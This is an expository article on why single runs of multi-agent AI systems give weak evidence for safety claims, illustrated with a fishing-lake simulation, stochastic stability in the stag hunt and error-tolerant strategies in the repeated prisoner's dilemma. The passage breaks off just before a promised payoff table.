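# Single runs, small noise and safety claims about interacting AI systems

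## Runs, seeds, regimes and what a safety claim asserts

A multi-agent system is a set of programs that each choose their own actions and whose choices affect one another. Examples include trading programs in a stock market and copies of a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that exchange messages while working on a shared task. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that such groups carry risks of their own. Errors that would be tolerable in one agent can compound across a network, and agents can come into conflict even when each does what its owner wants.

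Testing the group as a whole is also difficult because the same group, started twice under the same instructions, may settle into cooperation one time and fall apart the next. A tester who ran it only once would see one of these outcomes and have no way of knowing about the other. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) complain that most published findings about societies of language-model agents come from a single run, and that one history subject to chance cannot show whether a pattern would recur.

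### A lake that lasts or collapses

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the fishers choose privately how much to catch, the program carries out all the choices at once, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fish die out. The simulation stops after twelve months. Piatti and colleagues had language models play the fishers, and some of the models emptied the lake. The rules alone are enough to introduce the terms used in this section.

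If the stock at the start of a month is *h* and the total catch is *c*, next month's stock is 2(*h* − *c*), or 100 where doubling would exceed the limit. If the fishers always take 8 tons each, 40 in all, a stock of 80 stays at 80, and any distance from 80 doubles every month. A lake that starts with 81 tons goes to 82, 84, 88, 96 and then 100, where it stays. A lake that starts with 79 goes to 78, 76, 72, 64, 48 and 16, and in the seventh month the fishers take the last fish.

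Each of these histories, from the starting state to a stopping point, is a *run*. The full lake and the empty lake are *regimes*, persistent collective patterns. A regime's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system, without noise, settles into that regime. Stocks above 80 tons are in the full lake's basin, and stocks below 80 are in the empty lake's. Hammond and colleagues recommend viewing multi-agent systems in general this way, as quantities that change over time according to rules. These quantities are the agents' actions and the state of their surroundings, plus the agents' strategies if they learn. Nobody can write down the basins for a group of language models as one can for the lake, so a tester has to infer them from where runs end.

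A *perturbation* is a small change to a system. Suppose the lake is full and one fisher takes 29 tons instead of 8 in a single month. The total catch that month is 61 tons, the next month's stock is 78, and the lake will eventually collapse even though everyone goes back to taking 8 tons. If the fisher had taken 27 tons, the stock would have been 82 and the lake would have recovered.

That slip pushes the lake across the border between two basins. Other perturbations move the border itself. At a steady total catch of *c* tons a month, the border lies at 2*c* tons. A full lake still lasts with a catch of 49 tons, but a catch of 51 would put the border at 102 tons, more than the lake can hold, so every starting stock would end in collapse. Hammond and colleagues use the term phase transition for such an abrupt shift, in which a small outside change creates or destroys a regime.

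### Two games

Each fisher is tempted to take more and has to guess what the others will do. Game theorists study these problems in two much smaller games. The table shows one player's payoffs; both games are symmetric, so the other player's payoffs follow.

| Own action, other's action | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (or A), other does the same | 3 | 4 |
| Cooperate (or A), other defects (or plays B) | 0 | 0 |
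| Defect (or B), other cooperates (or plays A) | 5 | 3 |
| Defect (or B), other does the same | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A player who defects gets 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player could gain by changing alone. Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3.

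Repetition lets players answer a defection with later defections. How much this helps them cooperate depends on what they know about the end of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out the argument that players will always defect if the number of rounds is fixed and they know it. In the last round, neither player can be punished later for defecting, so both defect. Play in the round before therefore cannot affect the last one, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument assumes that players are perfectly rational and certain of each other's rationality, and people in long games of this kind mostly do not behave as it predicts.

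If another round follows each one with probability *p*, cooperation can hold even between fully rational players. In the strategy called GRIM, a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Against GRIM, steady cooperation earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). Defecting from the start earns 5 once and then 1 a round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well when *p* is one half or more. Permanent defection by both players is still an equilibrium too, so the repeated game, like the lake, has more than one equilibrium.

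In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together (action A), while either can catch a hare alone (action B). A single round has two equilibria, one where everyone plays A and one where everyone plays B. Both hunters prefer the first, where each gets 4, but A yields nothing if the partner plays B. If the partner plays A with probability *q*, then A yields 4*q* on average and B yields 2 + *q*, so A is better only when *q* exceeds two thirds. Against a partner equally likely to play either action, A yields 2 on average and B yields 2.5, which makes universal B the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a large population whose members drift toward whichever action currently yields more, the basin of universal A covers only the top third of the range, where more than two thirds of members already play A.

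### Noise, seeds and ensembles

Nothing in the lake has been random so far. Suppose each fisher has a 1 percent chance each month of making the 29-ton slip. This is *action noise*, a fixed probability that another action replaces the one an agent chose. A slip in any of the first six months is enough to empty the lake by the end of the year. The fishers make 30 choices in those months, so the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 percent. Runs with two or more slips later in the year add about two points. So 28 percent of runs end in collapse, even though every run has the same setup.

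That figure depends on when the run stops. A single slip in month eight leaves 48 tons in the lake at the end, and the run counts as a success, even though two more months at the usual catch would wipe out the remaining fish.

A computer draws such slips from a generator of pseudo-random numbers, and the *seed* is the number that fixes the sequence of draws. If the agents are simple programs, the same setup with the same seed normally gives the same run. Runs with language models are harder to repeat. These models choose each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero a model should always choose the most likely word, but two runs can still differ. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) attributes this to the software and hardware that serve the model, including rounding in the arithmetic, the splitting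 of work across processors and the grouping of requests into batches. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) similarly warns that when a company hosts a model on its own servers, a seed in the tester's program does not control the random draws on the server. A tester who reruns a seed on such a model may well get a different run.

An *ensemble* is a set of runs made to learn the distribution of outcomes. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate change, distinguishes ensembles that vary only the starting conditions, by tiny amounts, from ensembles that vary a model's internal parameters and ensembles of several different models. For agents, the main distinction is between repeating one setup and deliberately varying it. Repeating a setup shows how much outcomes vary from noise alone, while varying it shows the effect of a new prompt, a sixth fisher or another company's model, provided each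 variant is repeated often enough to distinguish its effect from chance.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, further divide changes of setup into design-level and representation-level changes. A design-level change alters the substance of the simulation, such as who can see whose catch. A representation-level change alters only the text that presents the simulation to the model, such as by turning a paragraph of instructions into a bulleted list with the same meaning. Repeating a run makes neither kind of change, so a thousand runs of the lake under one prompt show how results vary with the slips but not how they vary with the design or the wording.

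### Noise in training and noise in deployment

Chance also affects the agents before they interact. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model step by step, usually from a random start, so two training runs that differ only in their seed can produce different agents. This is *training noise*, as distinct from *deployment noise*, which is chance variation in what the trained agents do. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) study reinforcement learning (training by reward) and measure variation across training runs separately from variation across repeated trials of one agent that has stopped learning. They also track swings in performance within a single training run, which matter because when a developer stops training determines which version of the agent is released.

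Suppose one training produces fishers who together take 40 tons a month, and a second training, with a different seed, produces fishers who take 52. The 52-ton group empties a full lake in the fifth month. If the 40-ton group makes no slips, all of its deployments last, even if there are a thousand of them. Those deployments provide a thousand runs of evidence about those particular fishers, but only one about the method that trained them. A company that releases a single fixed model can rely on deployment runs of that model alone, but a company that retrains every few months and reuses its old test results is also relying on the training method. When agents keep learning after release, the two kinds of noise are harder to separate, because every deployment is also further training.

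### Four claims about safety

A safety report on a multi-agent system may assert any of four things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

- An *existence claim*: this harm can happen. These fishers can empty the lake.
- A *rate claim*: the harm happens at most at a given rate. They empty it in no more than 1 run in 100.
- A *comparison claim*: system X is safer than system Y.
- A *robustness claim*: the outcome stays safe under a stated set of changes.

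One run can prove an existence claim. If the fishers emptied the lake once, they can empty it, and later safe runs don't change that. The proof covers only the setup in which it happened, and the tester still has to rule out mundane explanations, such as a bug that recorded a catch twice. Safe runs can provide evidence that a harm is unlikely, but no number of them can prove that it is impossible.

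One run is weak evidence for a rate claim. In the lake with 1 percent slips, the system fails more than one time in four, but a tester who watches one run will probably see a safe one. By the common 95 percent standard, a single safe run excludes only collapse rates above 95 percent, and tighter bounds take many more runs. Single models have this problem too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which studies whether a model refuses harmful requests, warns that evaluators who use different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model.

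The *unit of analysis*, the thing that counts as one observation, is the run rather than the agent, and Ye and colleagues treat it this way. Five fishers who share a lake are not five independent observations, because when the lake empties, all five fail together. Averages can also mislead. If three lakes end the year with 100 tons and one ends with none, the average is 75, a stock that no lake had. Chan and colleagues advise reporting the ordinary spread together with the average over the worst fraction of runs, which is closer to what a safety report is about.

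Judging whether a failure rate is low also requires knowing the number of deployments. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend estimating, among other things, the probability that all of *k* attempts succeed. If a lake collapses in 1 out of 100 runs and a company operates 100 independent lakes, the chance that all of them last is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

A comparison between two systems is subject to the uncertainty in both. Suppose that system X collapses in 10 percent of runs and system Y in 30 percent, and that a tester runs each once. The two runs end the same way 66 percent of the time, which doesn't show which system is safer. In 27 percent of cases only Y collapses, which correctly suggests that X is safer. In the remaining 7 percent only X collapses, which wrongly suggests that Y is safer. When the two runs differ, about one result in five therefore favors the more dangerous system,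 and the tester can't tell from the two runs alone whether the result is misleading.

A single run is also weak support for a robustness claim because it tests only one setup, and repeating the run does not fix this. Without slips, a full lake from which the fishers take 49 tons a month would last through any number of repeated runs, and none of them would show that taking two more tons a month empties it. A robustness claim therefore needs a *robustness audit*, a planned test of whether the conclusion survives reasonable changes to the setup. Ye and colleagues hold that the audit should grow with the claim: modest for a simulation that suggests a possibility, stronger for one meant to explain why something happens, and strongest for one meant to guide policy. They are writing about simulations of human society, but the reasoning applies just as well to a company that wants to release a group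 of agents. Because no audit can cover every change, the claim has to specify which changes it covers.

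## How rare mistakes decide the long-run outcome in evolutionary models

Without mistakes, a large population that plays the stag hunt settles into whichever of its two regimes the starting mix favors. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) points out that classical game theory cannot predict which of two such equilibria will arise. Evolutionary models can predict this if players keep making occasional mistakes. Over a long enough history, the population spends nearly all its time in one regime, wherever it started.

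The idea goes back to *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Foster and Young, 1990). Biologists already had a test of stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone plays it, a small group of mutants with another strategy dies out. Both stag hunt regimes pass this test. A few hare hunters among stag hunters earn about 3 while the rest earn about 4, and a few stag hunters among hare hunters earn almost nothing. But the test covers one disturbance, after which the system can recover undisturbed. If small disturbances keep coming, an unlikely series of them will eventually carry the population from one basin into another.

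As Avrachenkov and Borkar (2018) recount, Foster and Young started from the replicator dynamics, equations in which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. They added a little noise, considered the share of time the system spends in each state in the long run, and then let the noise shrink to zero. A state is *stochastically stable* if its share of the time remains positive in that limit. Foster and Young showed that this property differs both from evolutionary stability and from being an attractor, a state to which the noiseless system returns after a small push.

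### The model step by step

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young), both published in January 1993, applied the idea to finite populations whose members make separate, countable mistakes. In a simple version of the model, every player chooses A or B each round and plays that action against everyone else. Before the next round, each player looks at how many played A in the last round and picks the action that would do better against that mix. Each player then has a small probability ε, independent of the others, of doing the opposite of what it picked. This is the action noise of the previous section. Economists usually call these mistakes mutations, and some interpret them as deliberate experiments or as the choices of newcomers who don't know the local custom.

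Without the slips, the population would settle after one round and never change again. Because any number of players might slip at once, any state can follow any other. The share of rounds the population spends in each state therefore approaches a value that doesn't depend on the starting state. These values do depend on ε, and the last step is to see what happens to them as ε goes to zero.

The players in this model respond to what the others did last, without trying to predict what they will do next. Young's version draws players from separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, and gives them even less information, since each responds only to a random sample of recent play. In games with two players and two actions, Young's model still favors the same regime as the model of Mailath and colleagues, so the prediction does not depend on one particular learning rule.

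### Ten hunters with a 5 percent error rate

In a population of ten players with the stag hunt payoffs from before, each player replies to the average of the whole population, including its own last action. Because the border is at two-thirds, A gives the higher payoff only if at least seven of the ten play it.

Suppose everyone means to play A. If three players slip, seven still play A, and everyone picks A again in the next round. If four slip, only six play A, B becomes the better reply, and the whole population switches to B. Leaving the A regime therefore takes four mistakes in the same round. Leaving the B regime takes seven, because A is the better reply only when at least seven players choose it.

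With an error rate of 5 percent, the chance that exactly *k* of the ten slip is the number of ways to choose *k* players out of ten, times 0.05 to the power *k*, times 0.95 to the power 10 − *k*. For the A regime:

- exactly four slips: 210 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95⁶ = 0.000965
- exactly five: 252 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁵ = 0.000061
- six or more: 0.000003

The sum is 0.00103 per round, so the A regime lasts 972 rounds on average. For the B regime, the probability of exactly seven slips is 120 × 0.05⁷ × 0.95³, or 8.04 in 100 million. Adding the probability of eight or more raises the total to 8.20 in 100 million, so the B regime lasts 12.2 million rounds on average.

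Over a very long run, the population alternates between stretches of these two lengths, spending 972 of every 12.2 million rounds, or 0.008 percent of the time, in the A regime. Counting slips, players earn about 3.76 per meeting in the A regime and 1.96 in the B regime. Rare mistakes therefore keep the population almost permanently in the B regime, where players earn about half as much.

| Error rate | Average stay in A | Average stay in B | Share of time in A |
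|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78 rounds | 110,000 rounds | 0.07% |
| 5% | 972 rounds | 12.2 million rounds | 0.008% |
| 1% | 500,000 rounds | 860 billion rounds | 0.00006% |

As mistakes get rarer, both regimes last longer, but the duration of B grows much faster. For small ε, the chance of leaving A is close to 210ε⁴ per round and the chance of leaving B is close to 120ε⁷. The ratio of time in A to time in B is therefore about 0.57ε³, which goes to zero with ε, so only B is stochastically stable. This limit depends on the exponents and not on the factors 210 and 120, so to find the stable regime it is enough to count the mistakes needed to leave each one, four for A and seven for B.

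Counting mistakes assumes that players make them independently, but copies of one language model may not. If one cause leads several players to make mistakes together, four mistakes can be about as likely as one.

### Risk dominance, and more than two regimes

The long-run outcome in this example is the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose action does better against a partner equally likely to play either action. In a game with two equilibria, it also has the wider basin of attraction, so it takes more mistakes to move the population out of it. Mailath and colleagues found that in games of this kind the long-run equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, even when the other equilibrium gives everyone a higher payoff.

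Payoffs affect the prediction only by changing where the border lies. If each hunter's share of the stag rises from 4 to 4.9, the border falls from 67 percent to 51 percent, and the population still ends up hunting hares. If the share rises to 6, the border falls to 40 percent. Leaving A then takes six mistakes and leaving B takes five, so the prediction switches to A.

When a game has three or more regimes, a population can get from one to another by several routes. The economist Glenn Ellison devised a method for comparing them, which Weidenholzer sets out. A regime's radius is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population out of its basin. Its coradius is the smallest number that is enough to reach the regime from any starting point. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the regime is stochastically stable.

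Ellison also accounts for intermediate steps, using the example of a mouse that needs two mutations to become a bat. Suppose each mutation has a 1 percent chance per generation. If a mouse with only a flap of skin cannot survive, both mutations have to happen together, which takes about 10,000 generations. If it can survive, the mutations can happen one after the other, which takes about 200. Two systems that need the same total number of mistakes can therefore change at very different speeds.

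### Waiting times and who meets whom

A long-run prediction is of little use if it takes too long to come true. In the stag hunt with a 5 percent error rate, ten players who start in the A regime (hunting stags) leave it after about 1,000 rounds. Twenty players need seven simultaneous mistakes to leave, which takes about 29,000 rounds. A hundred players need 34, and the average wait is 8 × 10¹⁸ rounds, or about 250 billion years at one round per second. The theory still predicts B (hunting hares) in the long run, but over a human lifetime these hundred players would keep hunting whichever animal they started with.

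Mailath and colleagues were aware that convergence can be very slow. Weidenholzer reports that their example is the QWERTY keyboard, which many people consider inefficient but which has so many users that independent changes of mind will not dislodge it in any reasonable time. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, therefore asked how fast such systems converge. He found that in large populations where everyone meets everyone, history largely determines what people play. The result is different if players meet only their neighbors.

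If the hundred hunters stand in a circle and each plays only with the two people next to them, a hunter with one neighbor playing A and the other playing B earns (4 + 0)/2 = 2 from A and (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 from B. One neighbor playing B is therefore enough to make B the better reply. If everyone plays A and two adjacent hunters slip to B in the same round, each gives the other a reason to stay with B and gives the neighbor on the other side a reason to switch. The cluster then grows by two hunters a round and, if no one slips again, fills the circle in 49 rounds.

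Two neighbors slip together somewhere in the circle in about 21 percent of rounds, so the average wait for a cluster to start is about five rounds. In a circle of ten, the average wait is 42 rounds. The change happens faster in a larger circle because it can begin in more places. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion* describes the same process for innovations, which gain local footholds fairly quickly and then spread from them through the network.

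Returning from B to A is harder. A hunter in the circle switches back to A only if both neighbors play A, and any remaining B can spread again, so at least half of the hundred hunters must switch to A by mistake at the same time to end the B regime. In Weidenholzer's general version, where each player meets *k* neighbors on either side, the wait for the risk-dominant regime grows like 1/ε*ᵏ* as mistakes get rarer, regardless of population size. When everyone meets everyone, the exponent grows with the population.

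Sandholm surveyed three classes of evolutionary models whose predictions don't depend on history, and concluded that only those with local interaction make such predictions credibly. Experiments provide some support for the local-interaction models. In *Coordination and local interaction*, Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998) had people repeatedly play a three-player game with one equilibrium that paid more and another that was risk-dominant. Those in fixed groups quickly settled on the better-paying equilibrium, while those who played with their neighbors around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. A follow-up, *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, again found less coordination on the better-paying equilibrium around a circle than in closed groups, and found no long-run effect from the number of neighbors. These results fit the predicted direction, but they don't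 show that people reached them through the shortsighted replies and random mistakes that the model assumes.

Whether local contact favors the worse outcome depends on how players behave. Weidenholzer describes models in which players can also move between places. In these models, a hare hunter's neighbors leave instead of switching to hare, and the places where people hunt stags fill up. Imitation can have a similar effect, because players who copy whoever seems to be doing best may take up A without weighing the risk that a partner won't do the same.

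### Fixed noise and growing populations

Stochastic stability is defined by holding the population size fixed and letting the mistake rate go to zero. Real populations have some given mistake rate and may be large. Holding the mistake rate fixed and letting the population grow instead can reverse the predicted long-run outcome.

*Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players* (Miękisz, 2018) shows this with a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo. Players pair up at random each round and play once. Those who get a chance to revise adopt whichever action earned more on average in that round, apart from occasional mistakes. Which action spreads can therefore depend on who happens to meet. Suppose a dozen players are all hunting hares and two switch to A by mistake. If these two meet, they earn 4 each while everyone else earns 2, so the others may switch to A when they get a chance to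 revise.

Leaving the A regime is harder. If one of the twelve players switches to B, that player earns 3, while the eleven A players average 40/11, or about 3.6. Two B players who both meet A players still earn less than the remaining ten, who average 3.2. With three B players, the A average can drop to 2.7, below the 3 that B earns. It therefore takes three mistakes to leave A and two to leave B, so A is stochastically stable although B is risk-dominant. In a population of four, a single B player can earn more than the average A player, and the result flips to B. Changing how players meet, or how many there are, can change which regime the theory selects.

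If the error rate stays at 1 percent and the population grows to 10,000, there are always about a hundred players on A by mistake in the B regime. Two of them may well meet and earn a high payoff, but the other 98 or so mostly earn nothing, so the average for A stays close to 0.04 and the pair's success no longer leads others to switch. Miękisz proves that for any fixed error rate, however low, only a small fraction of a large enough population plays A in the long run, even though A remains the stochastically stable action. With the error rate fixed, the population goes from B to A and back to B as the number of players rises. For any given size above the first threshold, a low enough error rate would restore A, but how low it must be depends on the size.

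A second difficulty concerns what should count as a regime. With a 5 percent error rate, all ten players in the earlier example do what they intended in 60 percent of rounds. All of a hundred do so in 0.6 percent of rounds, and all of a thousand practically never. The exact state in which everyone plays B thus disappears from view in a large population, although nearly everyone plays B all the time. In *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (2018), Miękisz therefore looks at a whole group of states, one equilibrium together with its small deviations, and calls it ensemble stable if the population spends almost all its time there at low but fixed noise. (The word ensemble here means a set of states, not a set of runs.)

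A strategy can be stable in one of these senses and not the other. Miękisz gives examples of three-strategy games between neighbors in which a stochastically stable strategy appears arbitrarily rarely in the long run. When the noise falls further, the population shifts sharply from one equilibrium to another. In such a game, a forecast based on counting mistakes is right as the noise approaches zero but wrong at the actual noise level. Miękisz advises estimating the real error rate and population size before deciding which limit applies.

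### What if mistakes depend on the situation?

The results so far assume that players make mistakes equally often in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, drop this assumption, and their result seriously undermines the theory as it then stood. It covers any evolutionary process with finitely many states and any of the usual ways of adding mistakes. For any long-run distribution that could persist without mistakes, they prove that some choice of small error rates, one for each state, makes the noisy system settle arbitrarily close to that distribution.

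So in the stag hunt, suitable error rates can make either A or B the long-run winner, or divide the time 70 to 30 between them. The same holds for every strict equilibrium of a larger game. Adding mistakes therefore doesn't by itself narrow down the long-run outcome. Only the assumption about how error rates vary from state to state does that, and the original models assumed that the rates were the same in every state.

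Suppose the ten hunters slip with probability ε when most of them hunt hares, but only with probability ε² when at least seven hunt stags. The payoffs, the rule of reply and the number of mistakes needed to leave each regime stay the same. Leaving the A regime still takes four mistakes, but each now has probability ε², so the chance of leaving is of the order of ε⁸. The chance of leaving B is still of the order of ε⁷. With ε at 5 percent, players in the A regime slip 0.25 percent of the time. The A regime then lasts 123 million rounds on average, compared with 12.2 million for B, and the population hunts stags 91 percent of the time.

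Mistake rates could plausibly differ between states. If mistakes represent experiments, players have more reason to make them in the poorer equilibrium than in a state where everyone earns the highest payoff in the game, as Bergin and Lipman point out. If mistakes represent errors of calculation, they should be more common in complicated situations. Experience should matter as well. Bergin and Lipman cite work by Lawrence Blume in which the error rate in a state falls quickly each time the system returns to it. Several long-run outcomes are possible in that case too, because the states that the population happens to visit early become harder to leave.

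Bergin and Lipman argue that without an account of what mistakes are and why they happen, there is no reason to prefer equal error rates to unequal ones. They do not claim that any of these error models is the right one.

A related objection is that the prediction can depend on which actions the model includes. Weidenholzer reports a finding by Kim and Wong that adding a single terrible action can reverse it. Suppose the ten hunters have a third option, C, which always earns −60, and that A earns −20 against it and B earns −40. No one would choose C on purpose. But if everyone plays B and one player slips to C, the average payoff is −2 for A and −2.2 for B, so everyone switches to A. One mistake is now enough to leave B, while leaving A still takes four, so the long-run outcome changes from B to A even though C is hardly ever played.

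### Which error models are plausible?

Bergin and Lipman themselves give the most direct reply to their result, which is to restrict how much error rates can differ. If the error rate in each state stays a fixed multiple of one common rate as they all shrink, the model selects the same regimes as with equal rates. Players in the A regime could make mistakes a twentieth or a thousandth as often as players in the B regime, and the model would still select B in the limit. The prediction reverses only if mistakes in one state become rarer than in the other by a factor that grows without bound.

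That rescues the theorem of Mailath and colleagues, but it is less helpful to someone who observes a population at only one level of noise. In the example above, with slip rates of 5 percent in B and 0.25 percent in A, the rate in A could be either the square of the rate in B or one twentieth of it. Under both rules, the population spends 91 percent of its time in A. If the rate in B drops to 1 percent, the population spends 98 percent of its time in A under the squared rule but only 8 percent under the one-twentieth rule. Forecasting what happens at lower noise therefore requires measurements at several noise levels.

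Another way to restrict the error rates is to say where mistakes come from. Myatt and Wallace (2002), in *Adaptive Play by Idiosyncratic Agents*, propose an alternative to the standard mistakes. Weidenholzer explains that in their model payoffs vary randomly and slightly from player to player, and the players choose sensibly. A player departs from the usual action only if the variation in their own payoffs outweighs the loss from departing, so departures with larger losses are rarer. Bergin and Lipman mention a similar argument by the game theorist Roger Myerson as another reason for error rates to differ between states.

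In the stag hunt, however, this difference strengthens the original prediction. A lone player who leaves the A regime gets 3 instead of 4, while one who leaves the B regime gets 0 instead of 2. A mistake therefore loses a player more in B, and if that makes mistakes rarer there, B becomes even harder to leave. In any symmetric game with two actions and two such equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where a lone mistake loses the player more. If players slip 5 percent of the time in A and 0.25 percent of the time in B, the B regime would last about 14 quadrillion rounds.

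The regime with higher payoffs gains if satisfied players make fewer mistakes, and the risk-dominant regime gains if players avoid mistakes that would greatly reduce their payoffs. Both assumptions seem reasonable for people, and the two effects may well operate together. Which effect is stronger in a given population is an empirical question, so the mathematics cannot settle the disagreement.

Where players meet only their neighbors, the error model matters less. Weidenholzer presents an argument by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi that the risk-dominant regime is then the long-run outcome under a wide range of error models, if the population is large enough. In the circle of a hundred hunters, two adjacent mistakes are enough to start the change from A to B. Even if each counts double, as under the squared rule, they equal four ordinary mistakes, while the change back takes at least fifty. Weidenholzer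 has shown that local contact also keeps added actions like C from changing the prediction, again if the population is large.

Bergin and Lipman's theorem still holds in the circle, since some choice of error rates would make A the long-run outcome there too. But if the ordinary slip rate is 5 percent, hunters in the A regime would have to slip at a rate below 0.05²⁵, or about 3 in 10³³. In a circle of two hundred, the exponent would be 50.

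## How errors change repeated games and the strategies that win them

In the stag hunt, a population recovers from one mistake, and only several at once can move it into the other regime. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a single mistake can be enough, because the players react to each other's past actions. The best-known strategy for this game is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Imhof, Nowak and Fudenberg note in *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?* that it won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, but that players who use it cannot correct mistakes.

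Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat with the payoffs from before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. Without mistakes, each earns 3 every round. Now Ann defects once by mistake. Ben defects in the next round while Ann, who saw Ben cooperate, goes back to cooperating. In the round after that they swap roles, and they keep alternating, so each earns 5 and 0 in turn. Only another mistake can end this. Cooperation resumes if the player who was about to defect cooperates instead, but if the player who was about to cooperate defects, both are stuck in mutual defection.

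### The drop from 3 to 2.25

A player's intended action, cooperate (C) or defect (D), flips with probability ε. The actions in the last round, written with Ann's first, determine the probabilities for the next round.

| Last round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (1−ε)² | ε(1−ε) | ε(1−ε) | ε² |
| CD | ε(1−ε) | ε² | (1−ε)² | ε(1−ε) |
| DC | ε(1−ε) | (1−ε)² | ε² | ε(1−ε) |
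| DD | ε² | ε(1−ε) | ε(1−ε) | (1−ε)² |

This is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each column in this table adds up to 1, so if the four states are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. Because mistakes can lead from any state to any other, the chain approaches these equal probabilities from every starting point. The long-run average payoff is therefore (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25.

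Two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 in the long run at any error rate above zero, whether they slip once in ten rounds or once in a million, but they average 3 if they never slip. One mistake is enough to move them out of mutual cooperation, mutual defection or alternation, in which they take turns defecting. Rarer mistakes make each pattern last longer but don't change the share of time spent in each, so all three are stochastically stable. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, accordingly found that the performance of tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise.

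Errors also erase the effect of the opening move. Two tit-for-tat players who both opened with defection would earn 1 every round without errors, but with errors they too would average 2.25. For this reason, *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) leaves the first move out of its description of a strategy.

The jump occurs in the endless game and may not show up in a short match. If both players begin by trying to cooperate, the expected average payoff per round over 1,000 rounds is 2.9995 with one slip in a million actions, 2.95 with one in ten thousand, 2.62 with one in a thousand and 2.29 with one in a hundred. A tester who used matches of that length at a very low error rate would see almost perfect cooperation from a strategy that loses a quarter of its payoff in the long run.

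### Three ways back to cooperation

A tit-for-tat pair needs a second mistake to undo the first. Each of the known repairs restores cooperation without one.

In generous tit-for-tat, a player always cooperates after their partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability *g* after their partner defects. If *g* is too high, the partner can gain by defecting. Suppose the partner defects once and then returns to cooperating. The partner gets 5 instead of 3 for the defection, a gain of 2. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, leaving the partner with 0 instead of 3, so the expected loss is 3(1 − *g*). The defection brings no net gain if this loss is at least 2, so *g* can be at most one third. A partner who defects in every round averages 1 + 4*g*, which is less than 3 if *g* is below one half, so one third is the stricter limit.

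If each player retaliates against a defection two times out of three, a slip leads to two further defections on average before cooperation resumes, because each retaliation can provoke another. Molander likewise concluded that some unconditional generosity fixes this problem in tit-for-tat without exposing a player to exploitation.

Random forgiveness helps because a partner can exploit predictable forgiveness. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes a simpler variant, tit-for-two-tats, in which a player retaliates only after two defections in a row. A partner who works this out can defect every other round and average a payoff of 4 per round.

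Under win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, a player repeats the last action if it earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0. When Ann defects by mistake, she earns 5 and defects again, while Ben earns 0 and switches to defection. Both now earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the slip. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) simulated the evolution of mixed populations, with mutation and selection, and reported that this strategy was unexpectedly successful.

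Win-stay, lose-shift also helps with a second weakness of tit-for-tat that Imhof and colleagues describe. Without errors, unconditional cooperators earn as much as everyone else in a tit-for-tat population, so they can become common by chance, and defectors can then easily exploit them. A win-stay, lose-shift player who defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator earns 5 and keeps defecting, which prevents such cooperators from spreading in the same way.

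Win-stay, lose-shift responds poorly to steady defection. Against a permanent defector, a player using it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector earns 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3. With these payoffs, each player in a cooperating pair also earns 3, and once errors reduce the cooperators' average, the defector does slightly better. If the temptation payoff were 4 instead of 5, the defector would average only 2.5.

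The third repair is contrition. A contrite player who defects by mistake accepts the other player's retaliation and keeps cooperating. If Ann slips, Ben retaliates once while Ann cooperates, and then both cooperate. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat* notes that contrite tit-for-tat requires public information about each player's standing, so that both players know who is in the wrong. If Ben misread Ann's cooperative move as a defection, Ann would have no reason to accept his retaliation.

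The next table gives each strategy's long-run average payoff against itself and against a permanent defector. Even two players who always try to cooperate would average only 2.99 at a 1 percent error rate and 2.89 at 10 percent.

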